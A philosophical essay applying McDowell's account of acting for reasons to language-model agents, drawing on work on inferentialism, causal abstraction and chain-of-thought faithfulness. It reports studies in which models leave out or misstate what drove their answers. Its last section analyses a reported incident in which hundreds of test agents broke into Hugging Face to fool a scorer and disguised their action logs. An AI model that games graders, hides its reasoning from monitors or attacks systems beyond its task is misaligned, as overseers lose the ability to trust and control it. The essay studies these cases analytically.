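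It therefore seems better to ask whether someone acted for a reason on a given occasion than to sort people into those who can act for reasons and those who cannot. A brain injury may explain why the woman cannot follow the argument, but it does not explain why she refused the soup if she would have eaten it once it had cooled. A carer who attributes the refusal to her injury is treating it like a seizure, and could discover the mistake by letting the soup cool and offering it again.

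## Do artificial agents act for reasons in McDowell's sense?

We could apply the soup test to a computer program. Suppose Ann asks a program to plan a museum visit for early in the week. It looks up the opening hours, buys a ticket for Tuesday, and prints "I chose Tuesday because the museum is shut on Monday". If the website had given Tuesday as the closing day, the program would have bought a ticket for Monday. The closing day made a difference to the booking, just as the heat of the soup made a difference to the woman who refused it. But a thermostat would pass a similar test. The test helped with the woman because nobody doubted that she wanted things and could sometimes say why, which people do doubt about the program.

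Ann's program runs on a *language model*, a very large neural network. Engineers train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then adjust it to produce answers people like. A *language-model agent* is a language model with tools that let it do things like search the web or buy a ticket. It takes in the result of each action and continues until the task is finished.

### What McDowell requires

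McDowell gives no official list of what it takes to be a subject in the space of reasons, but we can collect five requirements from his work:

- She has command of a language. In his lecture in Willaschek's volume, McDowell says that this is how one comes to inhabit the space of reasons.
- She has concepts, which she exercises above all in judging that something is so.
- Her thinking about the world is answerable to the world, by way of experience.
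- She can step back from what strikes her as a reason and ask whether it is a good one, and she stays ready to revise the concepts she thinks with.
- She has come to all this through an upbringing that initiated her into a way of living and judging that she shares with others.

McDowell states the first four outright. In one of his Münster replies, he illustrates the fourth with a man who saw certain women as witches until the Salem trials disillusioned him. The man could not help seeing them that way at the time, yet he now reproaches himself for it. McDowell says the man thereby accepts responsibility for having had the concept.

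The fifth is less clear. McDowell doubts that a creature could be born with reason, but he appeals to upbringing to show that reason is nothing supernatural. He says he needs only the "bare invocation" of upbringing for that, so he does not need to show that there is no other way to acquire reason. Readers who conclude that a machine would have to grow up among people are adding their own inference. Macdonald goes a little beyond McDowell's wording in a different way, when he explains that without critical reflection the pull of a reason would be no more than the power of a cause.

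McDowell had people and animals in mind, not computers. He discusses machinery mainly as something inside an animal, like Dennett's "syntactic engine". His argument from Church's theorem would apply to computers too, but it fails. So philosophers who apply the idea of the space of reasons to language models have had to work out for themselves how it applies.

### How far present systems meet the requirements

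Present models use language well by most ordinary tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can infer that someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time probably has a low opinion of him. It also describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model that can do this understands what it reads. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to older disagreements about what language and thought are, which suggests that better test results will not settle them.

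Stevan Harnad made a sceptical argument in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from one definition to another without ever reaching anything outside language. McDowell's requirement about experience reflects a similar worry. David Chalmers replies in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that a lack of senses is not in itself an obstacle to thought. He argues that "pure thinkers", who have no senses, could not fully master a concept like redness but could have it in part by relying on the usage of people who see. He adds that a model's text input might count as a sense.

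Chalmers may well be right about some subjects, such as arithmetic, but McDowell's requirement concerns thought about the world around us. Ann and her agent may both have only the website's word that the museum closes on Mondays, but Ann can walk to the door and look. We could give the agent a camera, and many models already accept pictures, but this would raise the problem of the frog's eye again. We would have to ask whether the camera shows anything *to the agent* or only sends signals from one part of it to another. The camera would meet McDowell's requirement only if the agent were already a subject that could see things with it.

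Judgement raises the same difficulty. McDowell follows the philosopher Peter Geach in modelling a judgement on a spoken sentence, so that someone who judges puts concepts together much as a speaker puts words together. The agent's sentence about Monday has this structure, but so does the notice on the museum door. The agent is more complex than the notice. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on research into the inner workings of models to argue that they do more than tally which words occur together, and that they form internal structures comparable to human understanding, though also different from it. For McDowell, such structures could at most show what *enables* a system to judge, so a description of the machinery could not settle whether it does.

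The comparison with upbringing is closer than one might expect, since people correct models as well as children. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe a common method. People compare answers to the same question and rank them. Engineers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score. If it gives the preferred answer the score *r*₁ and the other answer *r*₂, its error is

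−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With scores of 4 and 1, the error is about 0.05. With scores of 1 and 2, which put the answers in the wrong order, it is about 1.31. Training reduces the average error, so the reward model's scores come to match how people would rank the answers. The engineers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

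The formula includes which answer people preferred, but not why. Someone who prefers an answer because it is true and someone who prefers it because it is flattering provide the same kind of data. This is like the family that praises a girl for inferring that a herb cured a cold. Most parents also tell a child why she is wrong, and she can argue with them. A model's training text contains many explanations of why people are wrong, but in this procedure nobody uses one to correct the model. This is a limitation of one method, and engineers could devise others in which reasons play a larger part.

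### Must an agent be alive?

Reto Gubelmann, a philosopher who draws on Kant and the pragmatists, argues that current language models are not agents and do not even speak. Speaking is a kind of action, since people speak in order to warn, amuse or deceive someone, and acting requires an intention. Language models have no intentions, he says, so they perform no speech acts.

Gubelmann tests whether a system has intentions by asking whether we could distinguish its malfunctions from wrong answers it gives on purpose. Suppose a hunter asks a chatbot how to hunt deer and gets useless advice. Gubelmann thinks it makes no sense to wonder whether the chatbot was trying to protect the deer. But suppose the same chatbot gives excellent advice to people who want to photograph deer, and its advice becomes useless only when somebody mentions a rifle. It would then be strange to call the useless advice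 a malfunction. Gubelmann's reply is that the goal of protecting deer would have to be the chatbot's own, not another mechanism its makers had added. The argument therefore depends on what makes a goal one's own.

Gubelmann's answer is Kantian. A watch does what its maker designed it to do, but even a single-celled organism maintains its own membrane and takes in the energy it needs, and dies when it stops. No one gave it the goal of surviving. Language models do not maintain themselves in this way, so he classes them with the watch, though he suggests that they may be a first step towards non-biological organisms.

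McDowell gives this view some support by saying that the frog, unlike its optic nerve, has a life to lead. But he could not agree that a goal is mine only if nobody gave it to me. The girl who learned to share her sweets got that goal from her parents, and it seems to be hers because she now sees the point of sharing and could, when she is older, defend it or give it up. Being alive is not sufficient for having reasons, since a bacterium has none. Whether it is necessary depends on whether anything could hold itself to a standard if it had nothing to gain or lose. Ann will be annoyed if the museum is also shut on Tuesday, while her agent may not mind. However, McDowell never lists needs among his requirements for reasons, so using this difference against the agent extends what he says about frogs.

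*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches Gubelmann's conclusion with a different argument. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. It also argues that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, which in turn requires a causal theory of what people think and do. If this is right, models also lack something Tumulty finds in McDowell, the understanding that one's own view of the world is one among many. The premise about causes is somewhat plausible for a model that only reads, but it is doubtful for an agent that can change a line in a program, run the program and use the result, since this is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

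### Meaning as a role in inference

Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at Pittsburgh, developed Sellars's image in a way that seems more favourable to machines. He is an *inferentialist*, who holds that the content of a declarative sentence consists in its role as a premise and a conclusion (Brandom 2025, *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*). For example, "The museum is shut" follows from "It is Monday", given the opening hours, and it rules out "You can see the pictures today". Someone who knows how to make such moves grasps what the sentence means. This account does not begin with the senses or inner states, and a language model's outputs follow many of these patterns.

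Arai and Tsugawa therefore propose Brandom's account as a theory of meaning for language models. They say this lets them stay neutral on whether a model has a mind, because Brandom treats the norms of language as more basic than the contents of thoughts. They also acknowledge significant tensions between his philosophy and the way models work. Their proposal is modest, since a model's sentences could have meaning without the model asserting them, just as the sentences in a phrasebook have meaning without the phrasebook asserting them.

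Even the modest claim is controversial. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* holds that words need intentions behind them to mean anything, and rejects the reply that a concept's role among other concepts could provide the meaning instead. It grants that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. So whichever side is right, Ann could learn from her agent when the museum closes.

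Ryan Simonelli goes further than Arai and Tsugawa. Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the kind of awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the ability to grasp concepts and give reasons. Simonelli's "Sapience without Sentience" (April 2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models, and Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) cites it for the proposal that sapience can exist without sentience. McDowell would find this hard to accept, because he thinks of human reason as a power of an animal and doesn't believe that relations among sentences could, without experience, give thoughts about the world their content.

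Sambrotta draws the opposite conclusion from inferentialism, in support of the article he is discussing. He relies on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to one. A pupil who wrote 1002, 1004, 1006 by accident would conform to the rule "add 2" without following it. According to Sambrotta, training gives a model only statistical regularities about which words go together. It doesn't make the model responsive to norms of inference as norms. Someone who asserts something takes on a *commitment* to answer anyone who challenges the assertion and to withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. Models don't take on commitments, so Sambrotta calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but not their standing.

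His point about statistics is weak. The driver's nerve cells also conform to regularities, but nobody concludes from this that she was not following the rules of the road. Likewise, a description of a model's training is not enough by itself to show that the model has no reasons.

His point about commitment is much better. Suppose that Tuesday turns out to be a public holiday, and Ann finds the door locked again. When she complains, the agent prints an apology and books Wednesday. A human travel agent might lose Ann as a customer, and would probably check for holidays from then on. Unless somebody has arranged to store a record, Ann's agent will begin its next task as if nothing had happened. It is hard to say that it *stood by* its claim about Tuesday, or that it has now withdrawn the claim, when neither would have consequences for it. A lasting memory, which some agents already have, would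 weaken this objection, because a stored note to check for holidays would affect later bookings. Sambrotta could reply that the note corrects the agent's behaviour, but there is still nobody who was answerable for the mistake.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to test for commitment directly. He asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read its short answer as a set of commitments. He then pushed the discussion towards morally loaded words, and later told the model to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but in his judgement it did not clearly acknowledge its withdrawals as its own. This is slight evidence, because he examined a single answer from one model and did not compare it with human beings,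 many of whom also find it hard to admit that they have changed their minds. But the test is sensible, and it is close to McDowell's example of the man who reproaches himself about the witches.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we can't treat a chatbot as a proxy for its makers or users, as a spokesman is for a minister, and that responsibility for what it prints seems to belong to the chatbot itself. If the chatbot cannot answer for what it prints, then either chatbots do not speak or we must broaden our idea of responsibility.

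There is a position between these alternatives. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them, so a system can take part in a linguistic practice without being a responsible agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise argues that communication can succeed because the person at one end interprets what she receives, even if nothing at the other end gives or asks for reasons. McDowell could accept something like this. The position of Mars gives an astronomer a reason for a belief although Mars has no reasons, and the agent's sentence about Monday can give Ann a reason to stay at home whether or not the agent had a reason to print it.

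### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett thinks this worry about ownership is unnecessary. He says we can predict a chess computer in three ways. From the *physical stance*, we would calculate what its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, we would rely on how its program is supposed to work. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational player that wants to win, work out the best move, and expect it to make that move. Ann can reliably predict her agent this way, and for Dennett that is enough for it to have beliefs. If she assumes that it wants her to get into the museum and believes that the museum shuts on Mondays, she will expect a ticket for Tuesday. She could not have worked this out from the billions of numbers in the model.

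McDowell can agree that predictions from the intentional stance are useful and pick out a real pattern in what the agent does, but he disagrees with Dennett about whose standard of rationality is involved. The observer supplies the standard when taking that stance, whereas an agent in McDowell's sense tries to meet the standard herself. A chess computer protects its queen when it would be rational to, but it cannot wonder whether it is playing well. Being predictable in this way therefore does not make something responsive to reasons "as such".

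Dennett can ask whether this trying is anything more than further predictable behaviour. We judge that Ann tries to reason well from the way she checks things, admits mistakes and changes her mind when given a good argument. Language-model agents do things that look very similar. An agent that finds an old page of opening hours may print "This could be out of date" and search for a newer one. McDowell has to answer that such behaviour is *evidence* that someone holds herself to a standard, but not all that holding herself to it involves. This seems right, since an actor can do the same things while only pretending, but we then have to decide how good the evidence is.

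An admission of error is weaker evidence that a standard has been accepted when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. If a human travel agent tells Ann "I should have checked for holidays", we have good grounds to think he accepts a standard he failed to meet, because people seldom say this unless they accept one or want to seem to. A model trained on human writing would tend to print the same words at the same point whether or not it held itself to any standard. Its later behaviour would be better evidence. If it began to check for holidays when it booked theatres and dentists, without being told to, we would have more reason to say that it had seen what was wrong with the first booking. It would also help to know whether the reasons it prints led to its choices, which engineers would have to investigate separately. All this evidence would be inconclusive, as is our evidence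 about other people.

### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that models like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. Most people who write about this defend or deny one capacity at a time, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) singles out Cappelen and Dever as an exception because their defence is so broad.

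They start with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and insist that these are literally true. They then draw further conclusions using connections that we accept for people: whoever answers a question knows something, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts intends something. They reject any argument that a model cannot think because it is "just" a device for predicting words. They also reply to what they call "Games of Lacks", in which a critic names something that models supposedly lack, such as a body, and claims that nothing can think without it. They answer either that models do have it or that thinking does not require it, and they often point to human beings who lack it too.

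McDowell would agree with much of this. He shares Davidson's view that beliefs come only in networks, and he doesn't think that a description of machinery settles whether anyone is thinking. In his reply to Willaschek in Münster, he says that our idea of a thinker centres on ourselves and the people we can talk to, and extends as far as "mutual intelligibility" can take it, with no sharp boundary. In 1999 this included only human beings, because nobody else could hold a conversation. Someone who has spent an afternoon talking to a chatbot may feel that it now includes chatbots, but mutual intelligibility requires more than the person making sense of what the chatbot prints. Cappelen and Dever themselves speculate that models may have "alien" contents beyond human conceptual schemes. If so, the models would be further from McDowell's idea of a thinker, since he thinks we can recognise strange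 subjects only as "more of us".

He would also question the starting point. A recorded voice at a station answers travellers' questions in one sense, but we don't infer that it knows when the train leaves. To infer that Ann's agent knows something because it answered her, we must first be sure that it answered in the sense in which people do, and Gubelmann and Sambrotta deny that it did. Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that the recording would say the same thing whatever anyone asked, while the agent deals with questions nobody has asked before. The agent is indeed far more flexible, but that doesn't settle whether it is committed to what it says.

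Their comparisons with human beings work well against critics who rely on a single missing ability. Some people cannot see, others cannot move, and others cannot remember yesterday, yet they all think. But it does not follow that something lacking all these abilities could think. Like the girl in Tumulty's example, the people in these comparisons also have needs and, usually, other people who know them.

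Ann's agent does not fit well among McDowell's examples. Unlike a dog, it produces language and, as far as anyone can tell, has no needs. If it cannot answer for what it prints, it does not yet act for reasons as such, however much its behaviour resembles that of someone who does. This hardly matters to Ann for the choice of Tuesday, because the museum's closing on Monday was her reason, and the agent only acted on it for her. But suppose the agent also picked eleven o'clock and printed "because it is quieter then", although Ann had never asked for quiet and nobody at the company that made the agent had thought about it. The quiet was then neither her reason nor theirs. If it was not the agent's reason either, we have to explain the choice of eleven by the agent's training, as we explain a dog's rolling over on command.

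## What explains an artificial agent's behaviour: its stated reasons or its mechanism?

Suppose Ann asks her agent why it booked eleven o'clock, and it repeats that the museum is quieter then. A critic may object that she learns nothing from this about what happened inside the agent. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, thinks such critics misunderstand the question. People who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true. They do not want a record of the *activations*, the numbers that pass through a network as it produces each word. Nobody can supply such a record for their own brain either.

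Choi is right about what people usually ask, but his standard for the reply is too low. He explains that a model produces a justification the same way it produced its answer, by predicting words, with the answer now part of the text it works from. He counts the justification as correct if it fits the facts of the subject. By that standard, "It is quieter at eleven" is a correct explanation whenever the museum is quieter at eleven. But the agent might have booked eleven only because people who write about museum visits mention that hour most often. The quiet would then be a good reason to go at eleven, but it would have played no part in the booking.

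Ann could be asking for any of three things. An engineer could describe the *mechanism*, by listing the activations that led to the word "eleven". A researcher could offer a simpler *causal model*, in which the agent estimates how busy each hour will be and picks the least busy one. Or someone could give a *reason*, by telling her what counts in favour of eleven and that the agent booked it because of that.

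### When a good reason is enough

If Ann only wants to decide whether to keep the ticket, she doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at eleven. She can look up the museum's visitor figures and judge for herself. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a similar point about science and policy, where people do not, and should not, offer reasons as reports of how individual scientists reached their conclusions. A mathematician's proof is just as good if she first thought of the theorem in a dream. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey that defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, whether or not it also explains how the decision was made.

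Ann needs more than this to predict what the agent will book next month. If it chose eleven because that hour was quiet, it will choose another hour when school parties start arriving at eleven. If it was repeating a common phrase, it will keep booking eleven. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on a system's own decision process from *post-hoc rationalisation*, which relies on what an outside observer could see. It warns that a rationalisation may fit all past behaviour but fail to predict new cases, so anyone correcting a fault needs to know which kind of explanation they have.

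Programmers can avoid the problem by building an agent differently. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) discusses programs that contain explicit items labelled as beliefs, desires and "valuings", which bear on why the program chose one option over another. The program logs its steps. To answer "Why did you do X?", it searches the log for the conditions that had to hold before it could do X and for whatever made it select X. If X is not in the log, the program should answer that it did not do X.

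These explanations are faithful because they cite the same items the program used when it acted. But the programmer chose the word "desire", and the program would run equally well if the label were "D7". So a faithful report of what led to an action is not yet a reason in McDowell's sense. A language model has no list of labelled desires, so researchers have to find out what its outputs depend on in some other way.

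### Matching a simple model to a network

Researchers can change any number inside an artificial network and see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this ability to say when a simple model explains what a network does. They treat explanations that cite a computation as a kind of causal explanation, and they follow Woodward in understanding causes in terms of interventions.

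The main example is a puzzle that psychologists have set for children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of objects and have to say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two triangles and two circles do, because the objects within each pair match. A triangle with a square and a circle with a star also do, because the objects within each pair differ. Two triangles and a circle with a star do not. The obvious method is to check whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and compare the results.

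Suppose a network receives the first pair as two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are equal if the shapes are the same. Two of the network's *units* compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If the shapes match, both units output 0. If one number is 1 and the other is 0, one unit outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Together, the two units seem to check whether the first pair matches, though neither could do so alone.

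We can test this by giving the network two matching pairs, so that it answers yes, and then setting the two units by hand to 1 and 0. The corresponding change in the simple model is to replace "match" with "differ" for the first pair, which changes the answer to no. If the network's answer also changes to no, and the results agree for all the other changes of this kind, then the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In symbols, the requirement is

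τ(Run(*N*, *i*)) = Run(*M*, ω(*i*)).

Here *i* is a change to the network *N*, and ω(*i*) is the matching change to the simple model *M*. "Run" means working out what happens after the change, and τ translates the network's state into the simple model's terms. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the change and making it in the simple model.

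Geiger and his colleagues designed that network by hand. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the puzzle and looked for the same steps in it. The steps were spread over many units, with no group of units corresponding to any one step, and the researchers found them only by looking at weighted combinations of units.

Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and others that if we allow any translation, however complicated, every algorithm for a task is, under fairly mild conditions, an abstraction of every network that performs it. They accept the result but reply that a true claim of this kind may explain very little. A good explanation should also help us predict new cases. If a child has learned to compare the two pairs, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up and down. A translation contrived to fit the old shapes would give us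 no basis for predicting how she handles the arrows.

A researcher could study Ann's agent in this way by finding the activations that carry its estimate of the crowd at eleven and replacing them with those for a very busy hour. If the agent then booked ten o'clock, she would have good evidence that the expected quiet at eleven had affected the original booking, and that the sentence the agent printed for Ann was faithful. She would also have a better explanation than the engineer's list of activations, because hers would include only what mattered to the booking.

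But a causal model of the agent's bookings would still not explain them by reasons. If the agent always booked the busiest hour instead, the researcher could produce an equally good causal model of that, and she could not learn from either model that a crowd is a reason to avoid an hour. To know this, she has to know why people go to museums.

Geiger and his colleagues meet a related difficulty when they discuss mistakes. Suppose a network solves the puzzle correctly except that it treats one pair of different shapes as a match. We can say that it *misrepresents* this pair only if we prefer a simpler model of the network that fits less well. A slightly more complicated model, with the exception built in, fits the network perfectly, and under that model the output is not a mistake.

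They suggest two grounds for preferring it, that it is simpler and that the larger system containing the network may treat the output as an error and tend to correct it. Simplicity is not enough. If a network nearly always followed a bad rule and once gave the right answer, the right answer would count as the mistake under the simpler model. Correction is a better ground and closer to McDowell's idea of someone who tries to meet a standard. But it can also favour a bad rule, as the family's praise did when the girl credited the herb.

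### Do models print the reasons that led to their answers?

Looking inside a network takes a lot of work, so most people rely on what a model prints. Many models now produce a *chain of thought*, a text that works through a problem step by step before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of such a text as the extent to which its steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

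Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to questions, such as a suggestion that an expert favoured a certain answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the result as models using their chains of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues. Unlike the psychologists who laid out the nylon stockings, researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the cue, and so find out which individual answers the cue changed.

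Later studies looked at *reasoning models*, which companies train to write long chains of thought by rewarding them for success. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek mentioned the cue far more often than an ordinary DeepSeek model did. Chen and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results when they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. When further training led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

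These figures for Chen's study come from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases.

| Study | Model | Mentioned a cue that changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek, ordinary model | 7% |
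| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 are a reason not to compare the studies too closely, since acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the cue and on the method used to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. Another study that Young cites found that the same model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

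Young also searched for words that refer to the hints, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence of a hint and "systematically suppress" it. This conclusion goes beyond his evidence, because a final answer is usually a short summary, which can leave things out for many reasons. But the difference matters to someone like Ann, who may read only the final answer.

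*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", giving a plausible argument each time.

Even when a model doesn't mention a hint, the reasons it prints may have had some influence on its answer. Like Maier's swinging cord, a hint might bring an answer into consideration, and the printed argument might then determine whether the model gives it. To find out, researchers have to change the argument as well as the hint. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. According to Young, they found that the final answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. So there is no general answer to whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, because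 it may be faithful on some kinds of question and not on others.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59 with the model's own account of its method. One part of the computation estimated the sum's approximate size, and another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

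The schoolbook method does show that 95 is right, so the model gave what Choi thinks we usually want. But its explanation was a false account of how it reached the answer. This is not surprising, since its training text contains many descriptions of how people add and none of how the model does. A woman who knows by heart that seven eights are fifty-six may explain it to her son by counting up in eights. But she can add that she remembered the answer, and she would be misleading him if she claimed to have counted.

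### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. It told each agent to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

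METR explains the attack largely by what the agents wanted and believed. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any improperly obtained code. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

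This explanation has the same form as saying that a driver braked because she took the shadow of a tree for a man. The agents had the codes but went to enormous trouble instead of submitting them, and their false belief makes sense of this otherwise baffling behaviour.

The evidence for the belief is better than the evidence for how common each motive was. METR used AI tools to tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several tags. The tools tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. METR had no time to check these tags carefully. It also warns that the model it used often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

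The tags also rest on the agents' chains of thought, which may not be faithful. But their behaviour supports the main finding. The agents worked hard to disguise the record of their actions, which would have been pointless unless something was going to read it. Other behaviour is harder to interpret. One agent that had coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others failed to find a connection with the test, but METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

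Other explanations involve containment and training. METR points out that the shared system was not designed to keep its users from communicating. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in, but METR had agreed to leave training out of its investigation. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR separates the question of how an agent reasoned from that of root causes, such as a training run that reinforced the behaviour.

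Neither METR nor The Decoder mentions McDowell, but his distinction helps identify which of these explanations compete. The failure to isolate the agents *enabled* them to work together, as vocal cords enable someone to make a promise, but it does not explain why they used the opportunity to look for information about the scorer.

Training may explain how the agents came to pursue high scores without removing that motive, just as the girl's generosity is still hers although her parents taught it to her. But training could also undercut a motive. Suppose it had made the agents carry out any message that looked like an assignment from another agent. Some agents that printed that they were helping their "peers" would then have joined in whatever their peers were doing, and the benefit to the others would have played no part. The tools tagged 25 of the 100 agents as following a direct assignment,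 so this possibility is worth testing.

### Is talk of motives an explanation?

We would lose something by replacing talk of wanting and believing with a full description of the mechanism, even if an engineer might regard such talk as shorthand for a mechanism too long to write down. We would not see from a list of the activations in 700 agents that they all behaved as though a scorer would read their records. We would have to find that pattern in the list, and describing it would give us METR's explanation again.

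A follower of Dennett might say instead that talk of motives is a good way to predict what agents will do. It is, but METR's explanation also implies that the agents would have submitted the codes if someone had convinced them that nobody would read their records. This is a claim about what made a difference, so it is a causal explanation of the kind Geiger and his colleagues describe, although nobody has yet matched it to the network's internal workings. Running the agents again with the correct information would be a good test, but METR could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents.

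One of the investigators discussed the report in Planned Obsolescence, and a reader commenting on a copy of that post suggested a simpler explanation. Perhaps the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information helped it do so. This still explains the behaviour by motive, but with one motive instead of several. It does not easily fit the agents that risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. However, several of these agents had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose, and the reader's suggestion may be more accurate than it first seems.

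It is harder to say whether METR also explains the agents' behaviour by reasons. The agents took roughly the steps that someone with their aim and their false belief would have had reason to take if she cared about nothing else. Many agents printed objections to what they were doing. One wrote what would be excuses if they came from a person. It noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too, and concluded that it should continue.

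METR found that such scruples very rarely changed what the agents did, but in one case they apparently did. An agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for data, and asked the other agents for their consent. One objected that this would be *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get access to something), and the first agent dropped the plan. But agents that objected to an email while breaking into a company's servers do not seem to have understood much about what was wrong with the email. People can be just as inconsistent, though we can usually challenge them about it and see whether they change their behaviour.

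People who think these agents can hold themselves to a standard will say that the agents acted for bad reasons, and will blame them for it. Those who doubt this can still accept METR's explanation as a causal one. On that view, we use what a person would have reason to do as a guide to what made a difference inside the agents, and any blame for the attack belongs to the people who built and ran them.
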